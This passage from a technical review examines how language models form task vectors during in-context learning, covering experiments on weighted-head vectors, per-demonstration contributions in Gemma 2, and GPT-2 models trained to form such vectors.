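*Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* offers a related explanation, that the weighted-head task vector moves the model's last hidden state to where a well-prompted model's would be. The evidence comes from the small GPT-2 regression models, which work best at the longest prompt length they were trained on and fail on much longer prompts. The table gives the KL divergence between the distribution of last hidden states at that trained length, which serves as the reference, and the distribution on the much longer prompts. Lower values mean a closer match.

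| Added to the model on long prompts | Linear functions | Sparse linear functions | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.098 | 1.110 | 0.103 |
| Function vector | 0.646 | 0.572 | 0.223 |
| Weighted-head vector, trained on 56 or 126 examples | 0.532 | 0.260 | 0.016 |
| Weighted-head vector, trained on 101 or 201 examples | 0.300 | 0.096 | 0.038 |

(The larger number in each row applies to the neural networks.)

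The weighted-head vector brings the states closer, but how closely they match doesn't track accuracy well. On linear functions, training on the longer prompts cut the divergence from 0.532 to 0.300 without significantly reducing the error. The function vector's divergence was 0.646, not far from 0.532, yet it helped only a little.

One reason may be that the measure compares whole distributions over 25,600 samples. A vector could reproduce the right overall spread of hidden states while assigning the wrong state to each prompt. Some alignment is also expected, because training lowers the prediction error and the prediction is computed directly from the last hidden state. The result therefore describes how a sufficient vector works, but it isn't evidence that the model forms the same vector by itself. The researchers say the process needs deeper analysis.

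### How a prompt builds its own vector

Evidence about formation has to come from few-shot runs. Wang and colleagues studied how the demonstrations in a prompt combine, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They computed a function vector for each prompt separately, without averaging over prompts. Then they blocked attention so that the last token could see only one demonstration and the query, and recorded the vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ that resulted from demonstration $i$. The vector of the full prompt turned out to be close to a weighted sum:

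$$\mathbf{v} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

with one weight per position, fitted across many prompts. The sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector. Injected into zero-shot prompts, it also recovered most of the real vector's accuracy. So each demonstration supplies its own version of the task, and the heads add these versions together at the last token.

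The weights also depend on the content of the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous. In a capitalisation task, for instance, "B → B" is ambiguous because copying gives the same answer, whereas "a → A" isn't. The heads attended more to the unambiguous demonstrations, especially when the demonstrations could attend to one another. A further experiment tested whether this interaction improved the vector by changing where the heads attend or what they copy. The change in where they attend gave the most consistent improvement.

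This is a problem for methods that process demonstrations separately. I2CL gives "B → B" and "a → A" equal weight in its average, whereas a model reading the whole prompt would favour "a → A". This selection may be part of the advantage of a full prompt, and a plain average can't reproduce it.

*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) links the formation of task representations to accuracy. In a small transformer trained on artificial tasks, separate representations for each task appeared at the same time as the ability to use them, and in-context accuracy rose with both. In Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 7B, how well the hidden states separated the tasks predicted how well the model performed them. This is only a correlation, since a more capable model might well do better on both measures. Fine-tuning early layers improved the representations and the accuracy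 more than fine-tuning late layers did, which is somewhat stronger evidence that poorly formed representations limit performance.

### Models trained to form a task vector

Experiments on large models can't show whether in-context learning needs a task vector, because researchers don't control how those models were trained. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on artificial tasks, such as predicting $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}$ for a hidden list of six numbers $\mathbf{w}$. It then copied a hidden state from a few-shot run into a zero-shot run, much as Hendel and colleagues had.

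In a three-layer model, the copied vector gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, slightly worse than the few-shot prompt. Random predictions gave about 1.2. The best vector was usually in the second layer. The researchers found a vector only when the prompt format had no separator, such as an arrow, between each input and its output, although such separators work well in large pre-trained models.

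The vector became less distinct in deeper models. With eight layers, the copied vector was about as accurate as random guessing, although the model still learned from its demonstrations. The researchers think that deeper models spread the task over several layers, or compute the answer without first storing a description of the task.

They then changed the training so that a vector had to form. Besides the usual loss on few-shot prompts, the new training minimised the error of a zero-shot query with an injected vector:

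$$\ell\big(M(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M(x_{\text{test}};\tau_i),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big)$$

Here $P_i$ is a prompt with $i$ demonstrations and a query, $\ell$ measures the error, and $\tau_i$ is the model's hidden state after the $i$-th demonstration, taken from a layer chosen in advance. The second term improves only if that state represents the task in a form that the later layers can use.

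This worked when the chosen layer was in the middle or near the end of the model. The injected vector then did almost as well as the few-shot prompt, and few-shot accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. The models also did at least as well on prompts unlike those in training, with the clearest gain on prompts that switched to a different rule at the sixth position.

An eight-layer model can thus do in-context learning equally well with or without a vector at a particular place, so this ability alone doesn't imply that the model has one. Ordinary language models train without the extra term, and nothing in their training directly rewards storing a task at one layer and token. Whether a vector forms depends on the data, the format and the depth. When an extracted vector fails, the model may still represent the task somewhere else.

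The extra term doesn't guarantee that the model relies on the vector either. The paper compares the term to a bottleneck, but in a few-shot run the later layers can still attend to all the demonstrations, so the model could form a good vector and still answer without using it. Better handling of unfamiliar prompts suggests that the vector does affect few-shot runs, though blocking attention to the demonstrations after the chosen layer would test this more directly. The models are also tiny and the tasks artificial, so the results show what is possible in a transformer but may not apply to Llama.

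### The four explanations against this evidence

Repeated training runs find about the same direction for a task, so there may be one best direction to find. This gives some support to the view that a task is one direction, which averages estimate poorly. But Yang and colleagues compared learned vectors only with one another. If the view is right, an extracted vector should move closer to the learned one as the average covers more prompts, and nobody has reported this comparison.

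The evidence on how task vectors form best fits the view that the task is distributed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, every demonstration contributes to the vector, and the deeper small models seem to spread the task over layers. This doesn't rule out a single sufficient vector, because later layers can spread its effect again.

Studies disagree, for example, about how much injecting at many layers helps. I2CL needed all its layers, whereas learned vectors gained little from extra ones. Averaged over the eight models that Yang and colleagues tested, vectors at every fourth layer beat a single vector by 1.3 points in the printed tables, or by 3.0 points if two columns are swapped, as seems likely. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in token position. I2CL normally changes every token of the query, and when Li and colleagues confined it to the last token, injecting at all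 layers barely beat a task vector at one layer. Extra layers therefore seem to add little for either method at the last token. The rest of the difference probably comes from the poorer quality of I2CL's stored averages.

High accuracy from a trained task vector is strong evidence that a single vector can be enough for a model's later layers to perform the task, but it doesn't show that the model produces such a vector itself. Because the model may never produce one, failing to extract a working vector from its activations is only weak evidence that a single vector can't be enough.

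On simple classification, a roughly constant change in the final state seems to explain most of a learned vector's effect, which weakens the view that the shift must depend on the query. The view may still be right for two-way mappings, which the linear analysis did not include. The rank limit that Dong and colleagues derived for a single injected vector concerns these mappings. The transfer tests included antonyms, but only as a target for vectors trained on other tasks, so they don't show whether a fixed vector can encode a two-way mapping.

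None of the four explanations predicts that a learned vector would also improve few-shot accuracy. A vector that held only what the demonstrations supply should add little when they are already in the prompt, yet the learned vector raised Llama 3.1 8B's few-shot accuracy by about five points. The gain most likely comes from the several hundred labelled queries used in training, which could teach the vector things that eight demonstrations don't show, such as how often each label occurs or how SNLI's annotators use "maybe". The vector might instead strengthen a signal that the demonstrations supply too weakly. In either case, the vector differs from what the model computes from its prompt, so its accuracy can't measure how well the model represents a task in ordinary few-shot use.
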